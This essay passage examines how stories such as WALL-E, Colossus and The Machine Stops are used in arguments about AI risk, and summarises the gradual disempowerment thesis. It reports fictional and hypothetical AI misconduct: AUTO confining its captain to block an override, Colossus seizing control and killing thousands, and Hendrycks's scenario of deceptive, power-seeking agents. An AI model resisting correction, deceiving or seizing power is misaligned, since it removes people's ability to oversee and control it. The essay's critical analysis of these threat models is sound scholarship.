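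Gregory Currie, a philosopher of the arts, is more doubtful. In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) he accepts that people sometimes learn from fiction, but argues that much of what they take for learning is a kind of pretence. He thinks readers overrate authors' psychological and moral insight, and that claims about learning from fiction need serious empirical support. Elgin could be right about how a story can inform people even if Currie is right that it seldom does. Someone who thinks a film has taught them about technology should at least be able to say what they learned.

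Daniel Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and Thought Experiment*, presents defenders of fiction with a dilemma. If a story contributes nothing special, other mental abilities can probably replace it. If it does, nothing guarantees that its contribution will meet the standards of science and philosophy, or even be logically coherent. Dohrn is criticising a theory that explains thought experiments in terms of ordinary stories, but his dilemma also suggests a practical way to check an argument about AI.

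### Deleting the story

The check involves deleting every sentence about the story and seeing whether the rest supports the conclusion as well as before. If it does, the story was a label for an argument the writer had already made, but if the conclusion has lost its support, the story had replaced the argument. A passage can pass the check and still be wrong, so the check only identifies what needs evaluating.

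#### Wiener's wishes

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), used three old tales in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes back. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman frees a genie who has vowed to kill him. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw," a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a factory machine kills his son.

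Without the tales, Wiener's argument is that machines can act faster than people can understand what the machines are doing, so people may find out too late that they should have intervened. His real example was draughts programs, which could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. A person who cannot interfere in time has to get the instructions right at the start. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

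The argument doesn't depend on the tales. It also explains why they fit, because the magic in them carries out instructions literally, as the machine would. The bottle factory is as imaginary as the broom, but it works as a thought experiment because readers can see for themselves that maximizing output and maximizing profit are different goals.

Wiener's argument about Greek slaves is weaker, although it involves no magic. He says that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, and he uses this to suggest that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but he names no slave or master. A guess about history can be used in place of evidence as easily as a film can, and readers who look only for fiction will miss it.

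#### Russell's use of Forster

Russell discussed *The Machine Stops* in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He called the story "a pretty good exploration" of a world where everyone is looked after but has very little purposeful activity. As in *Human Compatible*, he argued that machines remove the practical need to learn. He added that children who grow up without human company do not become curious about physics, so he thinks such curiosity comes from a culture that rewards learning with grades and Nobel prizes. He thinks this culture might decay very quickly once the need to learn is gone.

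None of this depends on Forster. In the same episode, the presenter, Robert Wiblin, introduces the worry without mentioning a story. He asks how children who never expect to need a job will become sharp and informed enough to work out what they want AI systems to do.

Russell's argument does lose something without Forster's story, though. Right after describing the story, Russell calls such a future a disaster and mentions it alongside nuclear war and climate change. His reasoning about incentives explains how people might stop learning, but not why that would be so terrible if everyone were content. For that, he relies on listeners to share his dislike of Forster's world.

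#### One sentence about *WALL-E*

In the main text of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) say that know-how may erode as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E". An appendix describes the same danger without mentioning the film. In that account, AI makes more and more work cheaper and faster, and organisations cede control to AI to keep up with their rivals. People become economically irrelevant, find it hard to get back into automated industries, and so have little reason to gain knowledge or skills.

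The version without the film is the better argument because it specifies the pressure that makes organisations give up control and includes the loss of economic importance, which the film's passengers never discuss.

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes more use of the film. It opens its discussion of enfeeblement with the passengers, who are too weak to walk and change the colour of their clothes when they hear of a new fashion. Hendrycks then says this dystopia may be closer than people think. As evidence, he says many people can barely navigate their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, cannot phone relatives without a contact list, and cannot spell. He cites a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents could not spell "separate".

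Without the film's passengers, these examples show only that people let go of small skills when a tool is handy, not that they are on the way to being unable to walk. Hendrycks makes a better argument afterwards. If AI makes the world more complex while people become less capable, people may lose effective control. If events also speed up, competition may force them to hand over more and more important decisions. This argument doesn't depend on the passengers, but a reader who remembers only the film and the spelling will have missed it.

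Hendrycks also wrote two stories for the paper. In the optimistic one, a trustworthy laboratory dominates the market with safe AI. In the pessimistic one, competing companies gradually hand over their decisions to AI agents, and the deceptive, power-seeking agents spread fastest. He labels both hypothetical and fictional, and makes his argument separately. But even a careful author can start to treat a story as a forecast. Hendrycks introduces the pessimistic story as "realistic" before calling it speculative and far from certain a few paragraphs later.

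*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, contains the most modest citation. It describes how people delegate navigation, memory and decisions to AI in countless small steps, each sensible on its own, until they lose the skills and confidence to manage alone. It mentions the film only afterwards, remarking that the outcome "somewhat represents the humans from that film". The remark could be cut without loss. The claim that needs checking is that the process reinforces itself once it passes certain thresholds, and the film has no bearing on that.

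The argument in TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) fails without its clip from *Wall-E*, because the rest of the article gives readers no particular reason to worry. The light-hearted article is about "Wall-E syndrome", which it admits is not a real thing, and the clip shows readers what the danger could look like. The supporting evidence is a few questions, such as how many phone numbers the reader knows by heart. The article then says that history does not support the theory that people regress intellectually when machines solve their problems.

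#### Dadgar's documentary from the future

Armon Dadgar, a co-founder of the cloud software company HashiCorp, is a harder case. In a 2026 essay for the technology news site GeekWire, he says he has for years jokingly called *WALL-E* "a historical documentary from the future". The joke treats a fictional film as a record of what has happened, which makes it a clear example of fictional evidence. But most of what Dadgar then describes as the "WALL-E economy" already exists.

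He says the average American spends around 2.5 hours a day on social media, and Generation Z about five. He argues that food delivery apps financially burden the people who can least afford them, and that round-the-clock betting apps have led to more addiction, bankruptcy and suicide. He expects AI to make all this worse, for instance through a betting app that detects when a regular gambler has stopped and offers free credit to lure them back.

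Without the film, there is still a substantial argument that some popular services harm their users and that AI could make those services more harmful. Readers can check this against data. Dadgar's comparison with cigarettes, which societies came to regulate as the harm became clear, does not depend on the film either.

His forecast is less convincing. Dadgar also says that people are trading away everything for comfort, including their free will, and that each year seems to bring us closer to the film's "dark prophecy". Delivery apps, betting apps and AI girlfriends are different businesses with different customers, and the film makes them look like stages of a single trend. It may also have influenced which trends he noticed. Someone who started with a different film could have collected a different list, and Dadgar himself mentions an opposite trend, in which people deliberately choose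 less convenient ways of doing things.

Dadgar rejects taxing AI companies to give everyone an income because "bread and circuses" of this kind "couldn't be more WALL-Esque". There are serious arguments for and against such a policy, but he offers only its resemblance to a cartoon, which is not an argument. He therefore uses *WALL-E* as a label for his account of present harms, as a substitute for part of his forecast, and as his only objection to the tax.

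### When a story of comfort helps

The stories have mostly been dispensable so far, but a story can be enough by itself to refute a claim that something is impossible. Many people assume that AI could harm humanity only if the machines were hostile. A single coherent story of AI causing harm without hostility refutes that assumption, however improbable the story is.

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* is a counterexample to the assumption that machines that keep people safe must lead to a good outcome. Its robots guard people so thoroughly that nobody has anything left to do. A listener who agrees that this would be a bad outcome has to give up the assumption. The argument doesn't require estimating a probability or claiming that such robots will be built.

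The same point holds outside fiction. Hendrycks stresses that in his enfeeblement scenario, the AI systems "would only be doing what we told them to do". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes AI that helps people develop more intelligent AI which happens to be harder to understand. The first AI has reduced human control simply by being useful. Ideas like these are easier to understand once someone stops picturing a robot with a gun, and a well-known story about attentive machines may be the quickest way to change that picture.

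The counterexample persuades only people who agree that Williamson's townspeople have lost something important, and some will say that a comfortable life is good enough. It also shows only that harm without hostility is possible, so a speaker who wants to show that such harm is likely still needs an argument about incentives, such as the one in Hendrycks and Mazeika's appendix.

A familiar title can also give people a name for a worry that is hard to put into words. Rousse thinks such names matter a great deal. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise a pervasive kind of mistreatment and organise against it, and in his view Russell's phrase "human enfeeblement" turned a vague unease about AI into a recognisable concern. The title *WALL-E* does something similar for people who have never heard of Russell.

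An author can define a new term but can't redefine a film that millions of people have seen. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. It defines H as how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, and Q as the estimated probability, under given conditions, that people keep their influence or get it back. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − Q.

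A society can have a low H and a high Q if people have little influence now but will probably recover it. The passengers in *WALL-E* are in roughly this position, since they take back control of the ship and return to Earth. By this definition their loss of influence isn't permanent, even though people use the film's title as a name for permanent loss.

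## What screen conventions add to the picture of machine rule

The passengers in *WALL-E* get their ship back because the captain finds a machine he can switch off. A similar plot became something of a cliché in *Star Trek*, according to Michael A. Burstein and John Kenneth Muir, who have both written about television science fiction. Captain Kirk finds a stagnant society that worships a godlike being, and he destroys the being by talking to it.

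A narrative convention is a feature a story has because drama needs it, such as a villain, a hero or a decisive final scene. About half of the six stories fit the usual complaint about stories of machine rule, that they impose the conventions of a single villainous computer and a last-minute human victory. A speaker who cites such a story may bring its assumptions into the argument without noticing.

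### How the six stories go

In *WALL-E*, the company Buy n Large evacuates humanity from an Earth covered in rubbish, planning to clean it up and bring everyone home within five years. The clean-up fails, and in 2110 the company's chief executive, Shelby Forthright, secretly orders the ships' autopilots never to return. Nearly 700 years later, a probe robot brings a living plant to one of the ships, the *Axiom*, which shows that Earth is recovering. The ship's autopilot, AUTO, tells another robot to get rid of the plant. When the captain tries to overrule the old order, AUTO confines him to his quarters. He escapes, tricks AUTO with an image of the plant, rises from his chair and deactivates it with a manual override. The ship then takes everyone home.

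The people in "The Return of the Archons" obey a ruler called Landru, whose hooded Lawgivers keep order except during a night of mass violence known as Festival. Kirk and his first officer, Spock, blast through a wall and discover that Landru died 6,000 years ago, leaving a computer in charge. They tell the computer that it is evil because it has destroyed the people's creativity, and it destroys itself in response.

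The villagers in "The Apple" stay young and healthy and hardly work. In return, they feed the machine Vaal and obey its ban on touching, which it imposes because it needs no "replacements", meaning children. After two villagers copy a kiss they have seen, Vaal orders the village to kill Kirk and his crew. The crew stop the villagers from feeding Vaal, and Kirk's ship fires on it until it fails.

In *Colossus*, the United States gives a computer control of its missiles and protects it with its own reactor and a radioactive moat. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two start to communicate. When the governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile, and one destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The machines merge. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, joins a plot to disarm the missiles secretly, but Colossus has been watching and detonates two missiles,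 killing thousands. It tells Forbin that he will come to love it. He answers "Never!", and the film ends with Colossus in control.

*With Folded Hands* begins more like a business story. Small black robots arrive in a town and offer their services free. They replace police officers and bank tellers, and they ruin Underhill, who sells an inferior kind of robot. Then they forbid anything dangerous and operate on the brains of people who resist. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor, and the two men aim a beam at Wing IV, the robots' home planet, but the attack fails. After surgery Sledge says he is happy, and Underhill sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

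The characters in *The Machine Stops* live alone in underground rooms and exchange ideas over screens. A young man named Kuno reaches the surface and finds people living there, but his mother, Vashti, thinks his rebellion is close to madness. The Machine starts to break down, and nobody remembers how to repair it. When it stops, Kuno and Vashti die along with their civilisation.

| Story | One ruling machine or many | A place to switch it off | A hidden order or secret | A hero who wakes up | How it ends |
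|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WALL-E* | One autopilot, with a robot assistant | Yes, a manual override | Yes, Forthright's order never to return | Yes, the captain | People deactivate AUTO and go home |
| *Colossus* | Two, which merge into one | No, and sabotage fails | No hidden order, but Colossus conceals that it knows of the plot | Forbin resists, though he was never passive | Colossus rules |
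| "The Return of the Archons" | One | Yes, Kirk and Spock talk it into destroying itself | Yes, the ruler is a computer | Partly; a local underground helps the visitors | The computer destroys itself, and advisers stay to help |
| "The Apple" | One | Yes, the crew cut off its fuel and fire on it | No hidden order, though the villagers' god is a machine | No, visitors do everything | Vaal fails, and the villagers must manage alone |
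| *With Folded Hands* | Many robots from one planet | There is a target, but the attack fails | The robots announce their purpose; Sledge hides his past | Underhill sees the danger but cannot stop it | The robots win |
| *The Machine Stops* | One worldwide Machine | No, it breaks down unaided | No hidden order, but people live on the surface | Kuno, who cannot change anything | The Machine and the society inside it collapse |

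### Where the complaint holds

Five of the six stories have a single ruling machine, if Colossus and Guardian count as one after they merge. Humans win in *WALL-E* and the two *Star Trek* episodes. Of the other three stories, one ends with the machine still in control, one with the robots winning, and one with the Machine breaking down and the people who depend on it dying.

Humans win in three of the four screen stories and in neither of the two prose stories. This fits the idea that the pressure for a hopeful ending is stronger in film and television than in print, but six stories are a very small sample, and not a random one. *Colossus* also shows that a studio could release a film in which the machine wins. The critic Dave Kehr liked the film but thought the script "lacks an effective ending", though it is unclear whether he was objecting to the machine's victory.

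Print writers also face pressures that shape their stories. John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine that published *With Folded Hands*, had Williamson write a longer version with a new ending, in which people use psychic powers against the robots. D. F. Jones, whose novel was the source of *Colossus*, followed it in 1974 with *The Fall of Colossus*. By the start of his third book, the computer no longer works and Martians have come to take half of Earth's oxygen. A machine in complete control leaves a sequel with very little plot, so both writers may simply have needed something to happen, whether or not readers demanded a human comeback.

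*WALL-E* is the only story that combines a secret order, a working switch and a passive person who recovers. In "The Apple" no villager rebels, and visitors with a starship overthrow the machine. The underground in "The Return of the Archons" rescues Kirk and Spock from mind control, but it had not freed its own planet. Of the six stories, then, only *WALL-E* supports the expectation that a pampered population will rouse itself, and it is also the one that people in the AI debate seem most fond of mentioning.

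Some of these stories are poor examples of comfort. Colossus promises either "the peace of plenty and content" or "the peace of unburied dead", but the film shows only the threat. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek guide to film computers, quotes the machine's prediction that people will defend it out of self-interest. That would be relevant to comfortable disempowerment, but the film ends before showing whether they do.

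Landru controls minds, and Williamson's robots perform brain surgery on dissenters. The populations of *WALL-E*, "The Apple" and *The Machine Stops* mostly like their lives, but even Forster's characters face expulsion, and probable death, if they rebel. Force serves the drama, because a contented population gives a hero nobody to fight. A speaker who borrows such a story may assume that people losing control of their society would at least feel coerced, but in comfortable disempowerment they might not.

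### Building *WALL-E* backwards

Andrew Stanton, who directed and co-wrote *WALL-E*, says the film began in 1994, at a lunch during the making of *Toy Story*, with the question of what would happen if humanity left Earth and somebody forgot to turn off the last robot. He had no theory about where technology leads, but he found this the loneliest situation he had ever heard of.

In Groucho Reviews' *Andrew Stanton* (2008), Stanton calls *WALL-E*'s satire of Buy n Large "reverse engineering". He wanted the last robot to be a lowly janitor who picks through what people left behind. That required a lot of rubbish, which he explained by having people buy too much. Rubbish also suited the screen. In CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, he explains that he had to empty the planet in a way viewers could grasp in less than a minute without dialogue, and that even a small child understands a dump.

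Stanton started with an outcome he liked and looked for causes that would produce it, whereas forecasters normally work from causes to outcomes. The audience sees the causes first, as overconsumption leads to rubbish, rubbish to exile and exile to weakness, so the story can feel like an argument about where consumer society is heading. Each step might still be true, but how well the steps fit together is no evidence that they are, because Stanton chose them to fit.

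In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’* (2008), an interview that Disney supplied, Stanton gives his premise as "irrational love defeats life's programming" and describes everything else in the film as fictional devices that support it. He needed habits that keep people from connecting with one another and picked shopping and electronics, but he adds that "you could put anything in there".

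Stanton denies having had an environmental or obesity agenda for *WALL-E*, though he noticed towards the end that the film was matching the headlines in an "eerie, prophetic way". Presenting it as Pixar's considered warning about dependence on machines gives the film a purpose that its director did not have.

Williamson said he wrote *With Folded Hands* just after the Second World War, with the atomic bomb in mind, while thinking about well-meant inventions that turn out disastrously. Much later, he decided that its emotional force came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him too long in a crib. He had felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them. This helps explain why the story conveys so well what smothering care feels like.

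### Someone to blame

An antagonist lets a film present a conflict as a struggle against a character. In *WALL-E*, AUTO can lock the captain in his quarters, which obesity and an out-of-date instruction cannot do. Stanton wanted AUTO to be cold, calculating and soulless, and used a computer speech program for its voice. AUTO's design pays tribute to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, and the way it hangs from walls and ceilings makes it look like a spider.

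In an early draft of *WALL-E*, the title character led the robots in a revolt against cruel, boneless, see-through creatures, who turned out to be what humanity had become. *Pixar's Original WALL-E Ending Would Have Echoed Another Sci-Fi Classic* (Seibold, 2026) recounts that the creatures did not know they were human until the end, a twist Stanton compared to *Planet of the Apes*. He eventually dropped the idea because he found it too bizarre. The villains were human in that draft and the villain is a machine in the finished film, which suggests that the filmmakers wanted a villain before they had any view about who would be to blame.

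A speaker who takes this convention into an argument about AI assumes that if people lose control, somebody must have taken it from them, so the sensible response would be to find the culprit. But AUTO is an odd culprit in *WALL-E*. It has no ambitions and is carrying out an order from a human executive, whose company created the conditions on the ship. The order was reasonable in 2110, when Earth was toxic. The mistake was that nobody arranged for anyone to reconsider it, much as Wiener's factory owner found out too late that he should have stopped making bottles.

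In *WALL-E*, Forthright, the shoppers who buried the planet in trash, and the captains who let the autopilot, AUTO, fly the ship for centuries all share responsibility. If someone had removed AUTO a hundred years before the film begins, the passengers would still have been in their chairs. AUTO matters to the plot mainly because it tries to stop the captain when he finally wants to return to Earth.

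The film *Colossus* raises the question of human blame more sharply. Moria's review, *Colossus*, finds it almost impossible to believe that the military would hand everything to an untested machine that its own creator cannot unplug, and suggests that Forbin would be the villain in a modern version. In the film he remains the hero, and once Colossus starts giving orders, it is easy to forget the officials who made its power irrevocable. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the machine as emotionless and arrogant, and blaming an arrogant character is much more satisfying than blaming a bad procurement decision.

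Forster's story comes closest to having no villain. His Machine has agents that recapture Kuno, but it has no personality, and it seems to be mostly its worshippers who keep one another obedient. When a discussion of AI borrows a villain from one of the other stories, it tends to focus on the machine's motives. It then gives little attention to structural risk, the danger that arises from incentives and the interaction of many actors rather than from one agent's intention.

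### A moment to act

A plot needs an ending, and a decisive scene provides one. A *Star Trek* episode had about 50 minutes to reach its ending, which had to leave the crew free to visit another planet. "The Return of the Archons" and "The Apple" therefore both put the ship in danger. In the first, heat beams will bring it down within 12 hours, and in the second, Vaal is dragging it towards the planet.

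In "The Apple", Spock and the ship's doctor, McCoy, disagree about whether the villagers have a good life. The question is open to reasonable disagreement, since the villagers are healthy and practically immortal. But the deadline forces Kirk to act, and he ends the discussion by reminding his officers that they have a ship to free. He may well have been right to destroy Vaal in self-defence, but that does not show that the villagers were badly off.

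Something similar happens to the Prime Directive, the rule against interfering with other cultures, which *Star Trek* first mentions in "The Return of the Archons". The plot requires Kirk to interfere, so he decides almost at once that the rule protects only cultures that are living and growing.

A hero's discovery of a secret can also show the audience that the time to act has come. The captain in *WALL-E* learns about Forthright's order and then defies it. In an earlier version, AUTO took the plant into a room resembling a brain and watched recordings of the company's clean-up failing. Stanton cut the scene to preserve some mystery about why the plant had gone, so he was timing the revelation for suspense.

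The secret adds the assumption that people are passive because they lack information and will act once they have it. Two of the other stories contradict this. Williamson's robots announce their purpose on arrival, but knowing it does not help anyone stop them. Vashti hears the truth from her son but goes home without acting on it.

In an argument about AI, the decisive scene becomes the belief that the loss of control will be obvious while people can still reverse it. This belief affects what someone would recommend now. If a clear warning is coming, it is reasonable to keep handing work to machines until it arrives. Otherwise, people have to set any limits earlier, while the limits still look unnecessary and probably cost money.

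In *The Machine Stops*, nothing clearly warns people of the danger. The faults appear one at a time, Vashti and her friends get used to each one, and by the time the problems are serious nobody can repair anything. Forster still ends the story with an unmistakable catastrophe, but a society might also carry on comfortably for centuries without one.

### A switch to throw

A switch makes good drama because one person can throw it and everybody can see what has changed. Stanton had this kind of effect in mind when he rewrote the last act of *WALL-E* after a 2007 test screening. He made WALL-E more heroic by having him, already badly hurt, hold open the device that will send the ship home. The same effect would be hard to get from passengers who spend twenty years learning navigation and working out a new relationship with the ship's computers.

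*Colossus* is the exception again. *Evil AI @ The Movies* has a heading for a machine's design flaw, and concludes that Colossus has no fatal one, making it one of the few evil computers with a happy ending from its own point of view. The film's scientists act as if they were in the more usual kind of story, looking for the weak point and celebrating too soon when they think they have found it.

Stories in which the heroes hope to switch off the machine assume that it is controlled from one place that people can reach. Less obviously, they also assume that people can live without the machine once it is off. This second assumption fails in *The Machine Stops*, where the machine stops and this kills the people who depend on it.

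Zack Handlen, reviewing "The Apple" for *The A.V. Club* in 2009, thought the episode did not face how much worse Kirk had probably made life for villagers who have no idea how to live without Vaal. Keith DeCandido suggested in 2015 that the episode could have spent some time on what happened to them afterwards. Instead, their leader is distraught, Kirk assures him that his people can now live normally, and the ship leaves. Kirk is more careful in "The Return of the Archons", where he leaves advisers and educators to help rebuild the society.

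*WALL-E* ends differently, with most of the machines still running. The captain deactivates AUTO, but the other robots come to Earth and help restore the planet. The passengers no longer take orders from AUTO, but they still depend on machines. This may be the most useful detail in the ending for someone thinking about AI. A person could defend continued dependence on helpful robots as acceptable, but could not also cite the film as an example of people learning to manage by themselves.

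### People who recover in time

The captain is the passenger whose recovery matters most to the plot. In early versions he was obviously unintelligent and wore his hat upside down until it was time to challenge AUTO, the autopilot. Stanton later decided that the captain should merely be unchallenged, because he thought the audience would not otherwise sympathise with him. The plot also depends on the captain still being able to reason and plan, since he has to outwit AUTO in the last act.

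The passengers' bodies, the best-known image of what machines might do to people, owe much to the effects of weightlessness. Stanton told CinemaBlend that the idea grew out of a conversation with an adviser to NASA about long stays in space. Without properly simulated gravity, travellers lose bone, and as Stanton relayed it, "You won't get it back." People had joked that the astronauts would end up as a big blob, which he thought was perfect. He then connected the idea with technology that makes it easy never to get up, and mentioned the remote control in his own living room.

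Stanton first made the passengers in *WALL-E* blobs of jelly, then turned them into "big babies". He told Movie Mom that he loved using the step from infant to toddler to show humanity starting again. The jelly image fits the permanent bone loss in his account, but babies normally grow up, so the second image makes recovery seem natural before any passenger stands up.

That was a reasonable choice for a family film, but it assumes an answer to the question that makes enfeeblement worrying, which is whether people could regain what they had lost. Russell expects the loss of knowledge between generations to be very hard to reverse. A baby learning to walk is surrounded by people who already can, but nobody on the *Axiom* has ever grown a crop, and neither have their parents or grandparents.

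Stanton felt that half the audience at a test screening of WALL-E believed the humans couldn't cope on Earth and would die out after the film ended. Pixar addressed this doubt in the closing credits. Jim Capobianco, who directed them, told Art of the Title that the main goal was to finish the story and make clear that the humans would survive. According to Time (2012), the drawings show the passengers healing the planet, in styles ranging from cave painting to Van Gogh.

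Shmoop's study guide *What's Up With the Ending?* points out that the people in the film have no clue how to survive, and that the captain is promising the children "pizza plants". The hope comes from the credits, which cover the hardest part of the scenario in a few minutes of pictures behind a list of names. The sequence of art styles also makes the return of civilisation look like a replay, with skills coming back in roughly the order they first appeared.

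If human abilities only lie dormant until needed, enfeeblement is not much of a danger, and societies can wait and see. Otherwise, people have to keep practising while the machines still work, when practice seems pointless. A surgeon who has not operated for some years may regain the skill with training, but someone who never learned surgery, because a machine always did it, has no skill to regain. After seven centuries, every passenger on the *Axiom* in *WALL-E* is in the second position.

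## How people could lose influence without a ruling machine

In *WALL-E*, the captain regains control by deactivating a single machine, AUTO, and can then take his passengers home. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control of their society with no machine in AUTO's role. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released the paper in January 2025 and published it later that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

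Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
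2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also supply labour and thinking that the systems cannot do without.
3. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
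5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If influence declines in several systems together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second half of claim 2 is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government that cares nothing for children may still run schools because it wants skilled taxpayers. Duvenaud says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" and points out that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

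He also gives a historical example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began to educate its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and a musket army needed educated men. The elite resisted, but military competition forced them to accept it. If competition made rulers invest in ordinary people when they became useful, it might make rulers stop when machines are more useful. One case can't establish this, and plenty of states have educated their citizens for other reasons, but the example shows how people could benefit from their rulers' self-interest without anyone intending it.

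Duvenaud's example for claim 4 is short clickbait videos. Many viewers regret the time they spend on them, and the producers know what they are making. But a producer who switches to long educational videos loses viewers, and giving each producer an obedient AI would not change this incentive.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the rest of the argument depends on the first claim, which readers may pass over because it sounds so mild. Kulveit and colleagues need institutions to be responsive enough today for people to correct them. If they have overestimated that responsiveness, their later steps and proposals need to be reconsidered. Duvenaud partly agrees. He thinks people have never had much deliberate control over their civilisation, and that this has been tolerable because they were "the fuel on which civilisation runs". In his version, implicit alignment has provided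 nearly all of people's protection, so an argument that voters are already weak makes losing it more worrying.

### The economy

Economists are likely to object first that the amount of work is not fixed. Even if machines were better at every task, comparative advantage should leave people with paid work, since the machines' time would be better spent on other tasks. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks it would fail in practice, because employees can be more trouble than they are worth even at very low wages. Businesses do not want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and he expects adults to become similarly unreliable and troublesome compared with machines. Letting a human surgeon operate might come to seem as irresponsible as letting a surgeon's visiting child do it.

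If patients came to prefer AI surgeons, a hospital that kept its human surgeons out of loyalty would lose patients to one that replaced them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects the same competitive pressure at every level of society.

Workers could lose influence without losing income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60% of it, or 60 units. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while their share falls to 6%. Workers still receive 60 units. If prices haven't changed, they can live as comfortably as before, but their share of the economy is a tenth of what it was.

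The smaller share matters when workers compete with other people for the same thing. Before the change, owners of capital received 40 units of income and workers received 60. Now owners receive 940 and workers still receive 60, so owners have almost 16 times as much. A 30% tax on all income used to raise 30 units, of which workers paid 18. It now raises 300, of which workers still pay 18, or 6% of the budget.

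Suppose the owners use their money to bid for land and energy, perhaps for data centres, and the prices of both quadruple. Workers had been spending a quarter of their income on land and energy, including rent.

| What workers used to buy | Cost at old prices | Cost after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and land | 15 | 60 |
| Everything else | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 105 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 60 |

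Energy and land alone now take all of the workers' income, so they could live as before only if everything else were free. If they had been spending only a tenth of their income on energy and land, the old purchases would cost 78, and a fall of one third in all other prices would make up the difference. People can also move to smaller homes or use less power, so the totals overstate the harm somewhat. The totals show how exposed people would be to such a rise in prices, but not how likely it is or how soon it might come.

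The example has two limitations. Workers can own capital too. If they had owned half of it from the start, their total income would have risen from 80 to 530, and their share would have fallen only from 80% to 53%. Income is also a rough measure of bargaining power. If the machines still needed a few irreplaceable technicians, those technicians could stop the whole economy while earning very little of its income.

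When Wiblin raised the point about ownership, Duvenaud said he thinks securing people a share is a good idea, but that the protection is more fragile than it looks. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the political connections, but most of them missed out on the new wealth. An owner who no longer understands or contributes to the economy depends on others to keep respecting a property claim. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument that they would stop, and that people might collect a small rent forever.

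### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. When most revenue comes from AI companies, a government has less to lose by neglecting everyone else. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to a rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and asserts that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it obscures the example more relevant to comfortable disempowerment, since many Saudis live well but have very little say in how they are governed.

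Duvenaud uses Saudi Arabia as an example. Relatives of its many princes hold comfortable make-work jobs, and he expects that anyone who made trouble for Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince, would lose theirs. But he also mentions Norway, which had a strong democracy when it found its oil and managed to share the wealth. A government's reliance on oil money evidently doesn't determine how it behaves, and the institutions it had beforehand seem to matter a great deal.

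The remedy in the paper on token taxes is to tax the units of text that AI models process, and to pass the law before governments lose their reason to care. The timing makes sense, but the tax would make the government dependent on AI revenue, which is the danger described in the comparison with oil states. The law would also need to specify who receives the money and make that hard to change.

Soldiers also constrain rulers. Today, people plotting a coup have to persuade a great many armed people to go along, and if somebody announces on the radio that they are the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. Duvenaud suggests that with an automated army, a few people with administrator access might be enough to seize power.

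He also thinks governments tolerate free movement partly because they need people to go to work. He believes Canadian health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that the needs of the economy prevented this. Voters' impatience could also explain why the lockdowns ended when they did.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues also apply the argument to culture. A group whose customs stop it from farming, trading or raising children usually loses ground to its neighbours, so the customs that survive tend to keep people alive and productive. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-assisted coups, says they make "a great point" about this. Once AI makes human labour obsolete, customs would no longer need to keep people productive in order to survive, and culture could drift towards ideas that harm people.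 AI systems would also produce much of the culture, some of which might circulate mainly among other AI systems.

Davidson also had a doubt, which Wiblin raised in the interview. As long as people have most of the money, they will be the main customers for books and films, and their tastes will decide what gets made. Duvenaud replied that there may always be a market for culture that people like, but that it could become tiny compared with what machines produce for one another. On that account, people would lose control of culture largely because they had already lost economic power. The cultural part of the argument is probably the least developed, and it seems unlikely to hold if the economic part fails.

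### Why one system may not rescue another

People who hear only one part of this argument often have a ready answer. If workers lose their wages, voters can tax the companies, and if voters lose control of the government, a free press can rouse them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares such conversations to a shell game, where the pea is always under another cup, because whenever he asks about one system, the critic relies on another to fix the problem.

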